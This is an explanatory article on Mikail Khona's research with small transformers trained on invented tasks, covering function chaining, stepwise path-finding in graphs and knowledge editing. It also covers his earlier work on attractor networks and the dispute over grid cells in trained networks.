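# Mikail Khona's synthetic-task studies of how transformers reason and store knowledge

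## Who is Mikail Khona, and why study language models with invented tasks?

Mikail Khona is a research scientist at NVIDIA who trained as a physicist and modelled brain circuits before turning to language models. Three studies he co-wrote, published in 2024 and 2025, use the same method. The researchers invent a task and all its rules, train a small network only on that task, and then look inside the network for the cause of its behaviour. Rahul Ramesh led the study of whether such a network can combine skills it learned separately. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), the only one of the three with Khona as first author, examines why writing out intermediate steps helps. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examines why changing one stored fact damages others.

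Khona writes on his personal research page that he first encountered non-linear dynamics and biophysics in an undergraduate course at IIT Bombay, a leading Indian engineering institute. He then did a physics PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he worked in the lab of Ila Fiete, a theorist of the brain's navigation circuits. His early interest was in development: how an animal's brain can already compute at birth, and whether artificial networks would learn faster if they started with similar structure. He has since moved to what he calls "pure deep learning research". His page in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, is titled *Khona, Mikail* and lists one paper from 2020, on an inference task for mice, and two from 2025, both on language models. The paper on intermediate steps lists him at both MIT and the Physics and Informatics Lab of NTT Research,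 a Japanese-owned company. According to NVIDIA's author profile, *Mikail Khona*, he joined the company's Applied Deep Learning Research group in 2024 and focuses on pretraining, optimization and model architecture. Little is on record about his views beyond the papers and the research page.

### How a transformer works

All three studies use transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary models and symbols for invented objects in these studies. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An attention layer moves information between positions by taking, for each position, a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A feed-forward layer then transforms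 each position's vector separately.

Liu, Makkuva and Lee give a small example of how attention and feed-forward layers divide the work in *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, a survey of research with artificial tasks. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. For the string 10110, attention can average the five digits to get 0.6. The feed-forward layer can then multiply by five to get 3 and take the remainder after dividing by two. The remainder is 1, so the number of ones is odd.

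An input's representation at a given layer is the vector the network uses to encode it there. The network uses the top layer's representation to compute a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Training a model from scratch means starting with random weights, so everything the model learns comes from data the researchers chose. This helps with out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. With an invented task, researchers can withhold a combination and be sure it was never in the training data, which is hard to establish for a commercial model trained on trillions of words.

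### Rings of neurons

Before turning to language models, Khona studied attractor networks. These are recurrent networks (their units feed back on each other) whose activity settles into one of a set of stable states and stays there. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews the theory and the evidence. Its best example is the head-direction circuit, which tracks which way an animal is facing.

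The neurons of this circuit can be pictured in a circle, each representing one heading. Every neuron excites its near neighbours, while inhibition reaches more widely. If one group of neighbours becomes slightly more active than the rest, its members excite each other and suppress the others until a single bump of activity remains. The position of the bump is the remembered heading. Because the wiring looks the same from every point on the circle, the bump can rest anywhere, and it stays there after the input that placed it has gone. Feedback corrects disturbances that distort the bump but not those that slide it along the circle, so the memory slowly drifts. The variance of this drift grows with time and shrinks with the number of neurons. If the wiring is too uneven, the bump settles at one of a few preferred headings.

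To track turns, the simplest version of this compass has two copies of the ring, one with its connections skewed slightly clockwise and the other slightly anticlockwise. While the head is still, their pulls on the bump cancel. When the animal turns, a signal of turning speed strengthens one copy, and the bump moves in the direction of that copy's skew until the signal stops. The distance it travels is the turning speed summed over time, which is the change of heading.

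The evidence that brains contain such rings is strong. In rodents, recordings of whole populations of head-direction cells show activity confined to a one-dimensional ring, and activity that strays from the ring returns to it. The ring also keeps its shape in REM sleep. Khona and Fiete give this kind of finding the most weight because a simple stimulus could impose a simple pattern on almost any circuit, and that stimulus is absent in sleep. In the fruit fly, the circuit is physically ring-shaped, and researchers who traced its connections found the two skewed copies that the theory requires, although Khona and Fiete note that the circuit's full dynamics had not yet been mapped. Attractor models are still used well beyond navigation. Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain*, apply them to visual classification and to biases in working memory.

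Rings appear again in the editing study, where the vectors for related items lie in a circle. A set of points that forms a smooth shape like this is called a manifold, and drawing one on a page means reducing many dimensions to two. Nishi and colleagues used Isomap, which preserves distances measured along the shape itself, because ordinary linear projection can collapse or stretch a ring. They cite Khona and Fiete's review for that choice, along with a study of the head-direction ring that Fiete co-wrote. The link to attractor networks goes no further, because those networks hold a state through feedback loops, while a transformer passes information up its layers once for each token.

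### The dispute over grid cells

Khona's neuroscience also includes a warning about what trained networks can prove. Grid cells, in a region called the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal stands at a corner of an imaginary lattice of triangles covering the floor. They come in modules, groups that share one lattice spacing, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next. Neuroscientists connect them with path integration, the tracking of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, found units that resembled grid cells, and concluded that the task itself calls them into being. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, put it in a line: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid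 cells". (An RNN is a recurrent neural network.)

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this claim on more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting point and a stream of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to report its position. The team varied the architecture, optimizer, random seed and, above all, the target, which is the form in which the network had to give its answer. A network passed if its position error stayed below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-likeness.

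According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, and only about 10 per cent of those produced anything grid-like. The exact share means little because it depends on how many runs the team gave each setting, and the team deliberately searched near settings already known to produce grids. The comparison between training targets is better evidence. Networks trained to output plain coordinates, or distance and angle, developed no grid cells, and neither did networks whose output units each responded with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared when the target was a "difference of softmaxes", in which each output unit responds at its spot and is suppressed in a zone around it.

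Why that shape matters follows from the older, hand-built attractor models of grid cells. In these models two neurons a distance *d* apart influence each other with a strength

w(d) = a·exp(−d²/2s²) − b·exp(−d²/2t²),

where *a* and *s* are the strength and width of excitation, and *b* and *t* those of inhibition, which reaches further. Small ripples in the activity grow or fade depending on their spatial frequency *k*, and the frequency that grows fastest satisfies

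k² = 2·ln(bt³/as³) / (t² − s²).

A repeating pattern needs a *k* above zero, so *bt*³ must exceed *as*³. Ripples at that frequency must also grow faster than activity decays. Without inhibition, the fastest-growing frequency is zero, so activity is uniform and no lattice forms. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that when a network learns to match a set of targets, the correlations among the targets act roughly like *w*. Choosing a target with a suppressed surround therefore adds the ingredient that makes lattices, whether or not the network tracks position.

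Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. The width that the programmer chose for the target determined the lattice spacing, and almost every network produced a single module, whereas brains have several. Real place cells, the hippocampal cells that the output units represent, often respond in several places and over fields of varying size. When the team gave the output units those properties, the networks tracked position as well as before, but the grids vanished. Even the favourable setting was unreliable. In a dense search of the closely related "difference of Gaussians" targets, one run out of 1,086 matched the special target, and two runs that differed from it only in the random seed failed.

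An earlier study, however, had found that the activity of such networks predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as the recordings of other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the scoring method was responsible. It uses linear regression, which has more independent signals to combine when a network's activity varies along more directions. They measured the effective number of directions by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the activity along its principal directions. Networks with a higher ratio did have higher published scores. Schaeffer and colleagues called the evidence preliminary, though two other groups soon reported the same relation for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

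Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, by their critics Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), they took the paper they were answering as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and held that their theory already contained its results. They also maintained that the special target works over a range of widths, and released code in which simple bump targets produced lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues examined that code and found that it used a different architecture with heavy dropout, the random silencing of units during training. The lattices were square rather than hexagonal, and with little or no dropout they disappeared while the network still tracked position. The reply had covered widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and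 colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found grids at some widths and none at others.

In a further paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) challenged the theory's premises that each real place cell has a suppressed surround and that the population as a whole treats all locations alike. They concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

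The field has not fully accepted the critics' view. A later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), still counts networks trained on path integration among the models that "naturally generate a module of grid cells". But in its account, the need for an efficient code of position is enough to produce hexagonal grids, and path integration has the narrower role of aligning their axes. In a 2023 study, Khona's group trained its own model, a recurrent network, on velocities without position targets, and several modules emerged. According to MIT's *New AI models emulate natural intelligence*, Khona, Schaeffer and Fiete led the study.

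The critics showed that a network can succeed at the task without developing grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a general reason for this. An objective usually permits many solutions, and many different objectives can lead to the same one, so a network's resemblance to a brain does not show what the brain is optimizing. Khona told the McGovern Institute that neuroscientists can learn about brains from deep learning if they first "inject a lot of biological knowledge" into their networks. Schaeffer and colleagues advised modellers to map the conditions under which a pattern does and does not appear, which is fairly easy for a small transformer but hard for a brain.

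### The case for invented tasks

Large language models are hard to study because the data, the architecture and the training method all change together, and nobody knows the data in full. A researcher using synthetic tasks therefore picks one puzzling behaviour of large models and builds the simplest task in which a small transformer shows it too. Because the task's structure is known, the researcher can vary one feature at a time until the behaviour appears or disappears, and can inspect the weights to see how the network produces it. This produces a hypothesis precise enough to test in a large model.

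Liu and colleagues compare such tasks to the spin glass in physics and the Hardy–Weinberg principle in genetics, which are deliberately simple models that scientists used long before machine learning. They also report cases in which findings from small models carried over to large ones. For example, large models often direct a lot of attention at certain tokens, such as the first one in a text, that seem to carry little information. Guo and colleagues reproduced this in small transformers with a task in which most tokens follow from the one before and a few "trigger" tokens call for copying instead. They found that some parts of the attention layers are active on one kind of input and dormant on others, directing their attention to an uninformative token when dormant. They then saw similar patterns in the large models Llama and OLMo.

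Physicists find this style of work familiar. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, traces it to Philip Anderson's essay of 1972, "More Is Different", on how simple parts in large numbers produce behaviour that none of them has alone, and to John Hopfield, who in 1982 modelled memory by analogy with magnets. (Surya Ganguli is also an author of the grid-cell theory that Khona's group disputed.)

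Two separate groups of researchers use the word "physics" for their work on language models. Khona's three studies belong with the group around Hidenori Tanaka and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, at NTT Research's Physics and Informatics Lab and at Harvard's CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence. The other group, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, wrote "Physics of Language Models", a series of papers with parts on artificial grammars and on how models store and manipulate knowledge. Nishi and colleagues name that series among their inspirations, and the two groups use much the same method.

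The standard objection is that a small model may not work the way a large one does. Both the editing study and the study of intermediate steps mostly use two-layer transformers trained on a few thousand symbols at most, and a large model trained on human language may reach the same behaviour by another route. Liu and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found several competing strategies in transformers trained on an artificial task to study how models learn from examples in a prompt. Which strategy dominated depended on the length of training, the size of the model and the amount of context. A mechanism found in one setting may therefore be absent in another.

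The grid-cell dispute suggests a second worry, that researchers who design the data may find in the network only the structure they built into it, as when a model trained on circular data develops circular representations. This is less of a problem for the synthetic studies than it was for the grid-cell models, because the studies state the built-in structure openly and the findings of interest concern what the network does with it. The synthetic studies also require less extrapolation, because a small transformer shares its basic design and training objective with a large one, whereas a recurrent network shares neither with a mouse.

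Nishi and colleagues concede that larger models "may exhibit additional dynamics that our framework does not capture". They argue that an editing technique that fails even in a simple, fully specified setting probably shouldn't be trusted at scale, though success there would guarantee little. They also checked whether editing caused the same damage in Llama and in Mamba, a language model with a different design. Khona and colleagues present their explanations of stepwise reasoning as hypotheses and leave testing them in large language models to future work.

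## Can a transformer combine skills it learned separately?

ChatGPT was asked for the sum of the digits of the square of the cube of 8. It correctly answered 19 when told to work step by step, but answered 1 when told to answer directly. Cubing, squaring and adding digits are all common in training text, but this sequence of them probably isn't. Compositional generalization is the ability to correctly apply known skills in combinations that never occurred in training. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024) open *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* with the ChatGPT example. They trained small transformers on an invented task to find out when the ability appears. According to the paper's contribution note, Ramesh and Lubana conceived the project, and Ramesh led the experiments with input from Khona and others.

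### The task

Each input starts with five task tokens, which name five functions. Six data tokens follow, drawn at random from a vocabulary of ten, and the network must apply the functions to them in order. Some functions are bijections, which replace each data token using a lookup table. The same table applies at all six positions, and no two tokens in the vocabulary share a replacement. Other functions are permutations, which reorder the six tokens without changing their values. An identity function changes nothing, which allows chains of fewer than five real steps.

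Suppose the data tokens are digits and the input is 3 1 4 1 5 9. Let A be the bijection that adds one to each digit (9 becomes 0), and B the bijection that subtracts each digit from 9. Applying A and then B looks like this in the study's two formats:

| Format | Task tokens | Data tokens | What the network must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | A B | 3 1 4 1 5 9 | 4 2 5 2 6 0, then 5 7 4 7 3 9 |
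| Direct | A B | 3 1 4 1 5 9 | 5 7 4 7 3 9 |

Order matters here, since B followed by A gives 7 9 6 9 5 1.

In the main experiments, all the functions were bijections, and each of the five places in the chain had four functions of its own. Counting the identity, each place has five choices, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 in-order compositions. If any of the 20 functions or the identity can go in any place, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 possible chains, nearly all of them out-of-order. A chain's displacement is the number of places filled by a function that belongs elsewhere, so swapping the third and fifth functions gives a displacement of two. The team tied functions to places to imitate a bias in real text, where multiplication, for example, mostly involves numbers of one to three digits.

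Each network had twelve layers and was trained on 100,000 sequences in one of the two formats. Its score was the share of the six final tokens it got right, so guessing scores about 10 per cent.

### Results with and without written steps

When the steps were written out, a network trained on 100 random in-order compositions, about 3 per cent of the total, scored 100 per cent across all 3,125. One trained on 50 scored 98 per cent.

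A network trained only on the 21 single functions applied each one perfectly by itself, but it scored 47 per cent on chains of two, 14 per cent on chains of three and no better than guessing on longer ones. Adding ten longer compositions to its training raised its average over the 3,125 compositions from 14 to 93 per cent. The network therefore has to learn to combine skills from examples of combination, though it needs very few. The network's design also matters. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, could learn 50 training compositions almost perfectly, but Ramesh and colleagues never got one above 29 per cent on unseen in-order compositions.

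The networks generalized much less well to functions applied out of order. When one function in a chain of five was out of its usual place, the accuracy of the network trained on 100 in-order compositions fell from 100 to 11 per cent. Another network's training included 100 out-of-order compositions, single functions and a few in-order chains. Its accuracy on chains of five fell from 74 per cent when every function was in its usual place to 48 per cent when none was.

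Without written steps, the network failed even the in-order task. After training on 2,000 of the 3,125 compositions, it scored 66 per cent on a test that included those 2,000, slightly below the roughly 68 per cent it would have scored by memorizing them and guessing the rest. Shortening the chain to two bijections did not help, as a network trained on 500 of the 625 possible pairs still failed on the other 125. But when one function was a bijection and the other a permutation, training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough to reach 99 per cent.

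### Why a single pass is harder

In the step-by-step format, the network runs once for each token it writes, and each run can use the earlier results, so it only has to apply one function at a time. In the direct format, it must apply the whole chain of functions in a single pass through its layers. If the network computes function F in an early layer and function G in a later one, it can apply F and then G but not G and then F, because G's result comes after F's layer. To handle both orders, it needs a second copy of F in a layer after G's.

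Ramesh and colleagues estimate how much training data the network needs with and without written steps by comparing the task to collecting coupons. If each draw yields one of *F* coupons at random, a full set takes on average *F*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*F*) draws, or about 77 for 21 functions. With written steps, a chain of five functions counts as five draws, so about 15 chains should include every function. Without them, the network must learn a separate copy of each function at each of five layers, so it needs at least 77 chains. The estimate assumes that the network can learn a function from one example.

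This argument explains why changes of order are hard, but not why the network failed on in-order chains. In those chains, each function always had the same position, so a network could have put the first group of functions in its lower layers and each later group above the last, without duplicating any. The team proved that a transformer with one layer per function can solve the direct task. Training did not find that solution, probably because final answers reveal so little about the separate functions. In the example above, A followed by B turns each digit *d* into 8 − *d* (9 stays 9), and the combined table doesn't show what each function did. Recovering the functions from many such tables is computationally hard, and memorizing the tables is easier. A bijection and a permutation are easier to separate because one changes values and the other changes positions. Ramesh and colleagues suspect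 this is why that pairing worked. The order of the two also doesn't matter, since replacing digits and then rearranging them gives the same result as rearranging them first.

Later experiments by Yao, Du and colleagues support the idea that a single pass needs a layer for each step. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, they trained small transformers to link two, three or four facts without writing out intermediate steps. The number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of facts, but the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

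In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer transformer many single facts, only some of which also appeared in two-step questions during training. The transformer could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions before, but it always failed if it had learned that fact only on its own. The lower layers correctly identified the entity linking the two facts, but the upper layers had never learned to look up the second fact about it. When the team made the upper and lower halves share weights, in effect running the same four layers twice, the transformer could answer all the types of question.

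However, sharing weights may not always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a harder test, in which the linking entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. They also trained their networks to predict every token, as language models do, rather than only the answer. Both standard and looped transformers answered almost none of the questions correctly.

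### What attention and feed-forward layers do

Ramesh and colleagues also propose a mechanism for the step-by-step case, in which attention selects the function and the feed-forward layers apply it. They give three pieces of evidence. First, when they applied the network's final output step to the vectors at each intermediate layer, accuracy jumped after feed-forward layers but rarely after attention layers. Second, in a one-layer network, attention went to the current step's task token and to the data token the function applied to. Third, they worked out by hand the weights of a one-layer transformer that solves a simplified version of the task. Its attention layer copies the relevant task token to the position of the current data token, and its feed-forward layer looks up the result, using one hidden unit for every pair of function and value. With 21 functions and ten values, that is 210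 units, while trained networks needed about 500.

None of this proves that trained networks work that way. The readout shows when an answer becomes readable in the network's output format, but earlier layers may have computed part of it in another form. Attention weights show where information could come from but not whether the network uses it. The hand-built network shows only that such a solution is possible. The trained networks must differ from it in some respect, because its lookup table would work just as well for functions out of their usual place. A stronger test would swap one function's internal signal for another's and check that the output changes to match. The abstract in the conference proceedings is suitably careful and says only that attention layers "seem to select" the function.

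### Combining skills in large models

Large models also have trouble combining things they learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts. The models failed to combine two of these facts without writing out intermediate steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew. Ordinary pretraining at moderate scale does not reliably teach the skill either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had to combine two pieces of information given in the prompt. The best model scored about 50 per cent, where guessing would get 33 per cent, and it lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text came first.

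The most capable models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent right when the question was followed by filler (counting from 1 to 300), and 46 per cent without it. The newer GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions of four or five steps.

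Researchers disagree about whether models that can write out their reasoning need examples of combined skills at all. The disagreement centres on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is trained to repeat the successful ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a model that had already learned a set of functions on strings of text. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught it to apply new pairs and longer chains, whereas next-token training on the same data did not. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model already had the individual skills.

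*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. On chains of arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless earlier training had included some two-part examples, even though the model could solve the separate parts. The results may differ because some models succeed by chance more often than others, and reinforcement learning needs a successful attempt to reinforce. When earlier training includes a few two-part examples, the benefit extends to longer chains, much as it did in the small transformers. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent.

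In Ramesh and colleagues' study, the functions form a linear chain, each acting on the previous one's output, but many real problems branch. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution forms a tree of smaller calculations. Models trained by reinforcement learning could solve problems with tree shapes they had never seen. They learned to solve shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees that were heavy on the right side.

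### What this means for testing models

Ramesh and colleagues infer that a list of a model's single skills can badly understate what it can do. A tester who checked each of the 20 functions in their task individually would not learn that the network could also perform 3,125 chains of them. A model could therefore pass separate safety checks on several harmless-looking skills and still be able to combine them into a dangerous one. The problem may grow with scale, since *Skill Neologisms* (2026), building on a theory by Arora and Goyal, states that a model with ten times the parameters handles combinations of twice as many skills equally well.

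The inference depends on the model having learned to combine skills. Ramesh and colleagues accept that testing single skills is enough for a model that cannot combine them, and their own network trained on single functions was such a model. A list of skills can even overstate what a model can do. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often models that could do both steps of a task separately failed to do them together. The largest Llama 3 model failed in 39 per cent of these cases and GPT-4o in 49 per cent, but o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, failed in only 18 per cent.

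Testers therefore need to try combinations directly and let the model write out its reasoning, since a test that requires immediate answers could miss most of what the model can do. They also need to repeat the tests after further training, because ten added examples took one network from combining almost nothing to performing thousands of chains. Testers can't try every combination, but they can at least include unfamiliar orders, because success on the usual orders predicted almost nothing about success on unfamiliar ones.

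## Why does writing out intermediate steps help a transformer?

Writing out intermediate steps improves a transformer's answers, but the reason is not obvious because the steps add no new information about the problem. In the function-chaining task, they let the network apply one function at a time. To look for a more general explanation, Khona and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links.

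### Turning a problem into a path

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks between three rods, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle can be treated as a graph, where each arrangement of the disks is a node and each legal move is a link. With two disks, an arrangement can be written as two numbers, the rod of the small disk and the rod of the large one. To move both disks from rod 1 to rod 3, the player goes from 1-1 to 2-1, then to 2-3, then to 3-3. Solving the puzzle means finding a path from the start node to the goal node.

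The study uses directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), whose links run one way and never loop back. The Tower of Hanoi is only a rough analogy, because its moves can be undone. Each graph has 200 nodes. In the random graphs, the nodes have a fixed order, and each node links to each later node with probability 0.05. In the layered graphs, the nodes form ten layers of 20, and each node links only to nodes in the next layer, again with probability 0.05 for each possible link. Nodes are generally further apart in the layered graphs.

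The team trained two-layer transformers from scratch on one graph at a time. The graph never appeared in the prompt, so the model had to store it in its weights. The training data contained every single link, the paths between 20 per cent of the connected pairs of nodes, and an equal number of unconnected pairs. Some models learned to write a path before giving a verdict (stepwise inference), and others learned to give only the verdict (direct inference). This is one sample, with start node X4 and goal node X2:

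| Format | Training sample |
|---|---|
| Stepwise | goal: X2 X4 X3 X6 X2 *path* |
| Direct | goal: X2 X4 *path* |

### The stepwise inference gap

The models that wrote out steps were better at judging whether a path existed between new pairs of nodes. Khona and colleagues call this difference the stepwise inference gap. The gap was larger in layered graphs than in random graphs, and it remained when the team replaced up to 20 per cent of the training tokens with random ones. Adding links to a layered graph made the gap smaller.

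To find out why writing out steps helps, the team limited the length of the training paths in a layered graph and tested the models on nodes that were further apart. The shorter the training paths, the greater the advantage of writing out steps over answering directly. The team proposes that the model joins fragments of paths it has seen. Suppose the training data contain a path from A through B to C and another from C through D to E, but never pair A with E. A model that writes out steps can go from A to E one familiar link at a time, whereas a model that answers directly has to infer the whole connection at once.

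The comparison has a weakness, because the stepwise models learned from full paths and the direct models only from endpoints and verdicts. The stepwise models therefore had richer training data as well as more room to work. An earlier study avoids this problem by prompting the same trained model both ways. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proposed that steps help because training data are local, meaning that each text covers a few closely related things. A page about France names its capital and a page about Paris describes the climate, but few pages give the climate of France's capital. If A influences C only through B, a model can combine what it learned separately:

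P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps help in a simple case, where an idealized model is trained only on neighbouring pairs of variables in a chain. The model's direct answer about a distant pair is a uniform guess. If it works through the variables in between, its estimate is *m* times the true probability plus (1 − *m*) times a uniform guess, with *m* between 0 and 1. The squared error is therefore (1 − *m*)² times that of the direct answer.

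They then trained transformers on ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. When each training sample showed a small neighbourhood of related variables, the models estimated probabilities much better for pairs of variables they had not seen together if they first generated other variables. Generating irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps also helped little when the samples grouped unrelated variables or showed nearly all the variables at once. For pairs that had appeared together in local samples, the models' direct estimates were already almost perfect.

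Both studies attribute the benefit to training data that contain the pieces of a connection but not the whole. This is probably not the only reason. According to *Iteration Head* (2024), transformers can also use the tokens they write as a kind of memory tape, which lets them solve a larger class of problems.

### How the model chooses the next node

To see how a model picks its steps, Khona and colleagues trained a simpler transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Its attention was concentrated on the goal node and the current node. They then replaced the network with a short procedure that uses its learned vectors:

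1. Take the value vectors of the goal and the current node. (A token's value vector is the information that attention copies from it.)
2. Add the two vectors.
3. Compute the inner product of the sum with every token's embedding, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Write the token with the largest inner product, and repeat from there.

The score of a candidate node is therefore

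(v_goal + v_current) · e_next = v_goal · e_next + v_current · e_next.

The goal's part of the score can be higher for nodes near the goal, and the current node's part can be higher for nodes that the current node links to. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to the goal G, and C links to D, which links to G. In the invented embeddings below, the first entry marks the nodes that A links to, the second marks the node that B links to, and the third is 3 minus the distance to G. Let the value vectors be (5, 0, 0) for A, (0, 5, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for G.

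| Candidate | Embedding | Score when at A | Score when at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0, 2) | 7 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| D | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| G | (0, 1, 3) | 3 | 8 |

At A, the value vectors sum to (5, 0, 1), so the procedure picks B. At B, they sum to (0, 5, 1), so it picks G. It writes A B G. C was also a valid move from A, but the procedure didn't pick it because C is one link further from the goal than B.

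A trained network spreads this information over many vector entries. For a graph of 200 nodes, it needed vectors of about 20 entries to handle all unseen pairs of nodes. The inner product between the goal's value vector and a candidate's embedding fell as the average path between the two nodes got longer.

The procedure reached the goal by a valid path for 99.8 per cent of 500 unseen pairs, compared with 99.6 per cent for the network. The two produced identical paths for over 75 per cent of 2,000 pairs. Where they differed, both could still be right, since there are often several valid paths. The evidence is strong for this one-layer model, but the two-layer models in the other experiments may work differently.

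The procedure would explain why the two-layer models tended to write short paths. In random graphs, their paths were shorter on average than the true paths between the same nodes. Khona and colleagues suggest that a similar bias could make a language model leave out important steps. The graph task does not test this, because a short path there is as correct as a long one.

The toy example also shows a trade-off between diversity and accuracy. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a lower-scoring token. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). At temperature 1, the toy model at A picks B 72 per cent of the time, C 26 per cent and an invalid node 2 per cent. At temperature 3, it picks an invalid node about a quarter of the time. Khona and colleagues prompted a trained model 3,000 times with the same start and goal, at temperatures from 0 to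 3. Higher temperatures produced more varied paths but more failures, so the number of different valid paths was highest at an intermediate temperature.

The models first learned to avoid links that don't exist. From about the 200th training step, they also began learning to reach the goal.

### Maps in the weights

Later studies also found that transformers can store a graph as a kind of map. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that the embeddings of two-layer models trained to find shortest paths closely matched coordinates that mathematicians compute from a graph's links.

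*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of storing links between nodes. In an associative memory, the node vectors are arbitrary and a separate matrix stores the direct links as a lookup table. In a geometric memory, the vectors themselves are arranged so that nodes connected through several links also lie close together.

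Their test used a star-shaped graph, with many separate paths leading out from a centre. Given the last node of a path, the model had to name the first. If it had stored the links as a lookup table, it would have had to trace up to ten of them backwards in a single pass. Yet transformers reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The vectors for the two ends of each path lay close together, so one comparison was enough. This geometry appeared even when training included only single links. On a tiny graph, the lookup table formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. Khona's models similarly learned links before goals.

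A good enough map can therefore make written steps unnecessary. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that the earlier graph task was easier in some ways, because its paths varied in length, the model was trained on every node of a path, and training and test paths could overlap.

*ALPINE* (2024) found a stricter limit. Its simplified one-layer transformer learned that one node leads to another only if a training path had shown it. If it had learned only that A leads to B and B leads to C, it could not infer that A leads to C. In Khona and colleagues' test on random unseen pairs, training paths from other starting points had probably already shown many of the intermediate nodes leading to the goal. The test with limited path lengths is therefore better evidence that models join fragments.

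### Following worked examples

Users often put worked examples in a prompt. To imitate this, Khona and colleagues built ten random graphs of 100 nodes each and used extra links to join several of them into a chain. Each example in the prompt showed a path from one subgraph to the next, and the model then had to produce a path through the whole chain. The extra links differed between prompts, so the model had to learn them from the examples.

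The team kept 10 of the 45 possible pairings of subgraphs out of training, and the model could still follow chains that contained them. But it failed when a chain had more than four intermediate subgraphs, the most it had seen in training. When the prompt showed two conflicting routes to the same goal, the model usually took the first.

The failure on longer chains may simply come from how this kind of transformer encodes position. It learns a separate vector for each position in its input, and longer chains reach positions that it has rarely or never used.

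### Do large models fail on longer chains?

Khona and colleagues predicted that large models would also fail on reasoning chains longer than those in their training data, even when they write out their steps. This prediction has held up fairly well for models that only learn to imitate worked solutions, but not for models trained by reinforcement learning.

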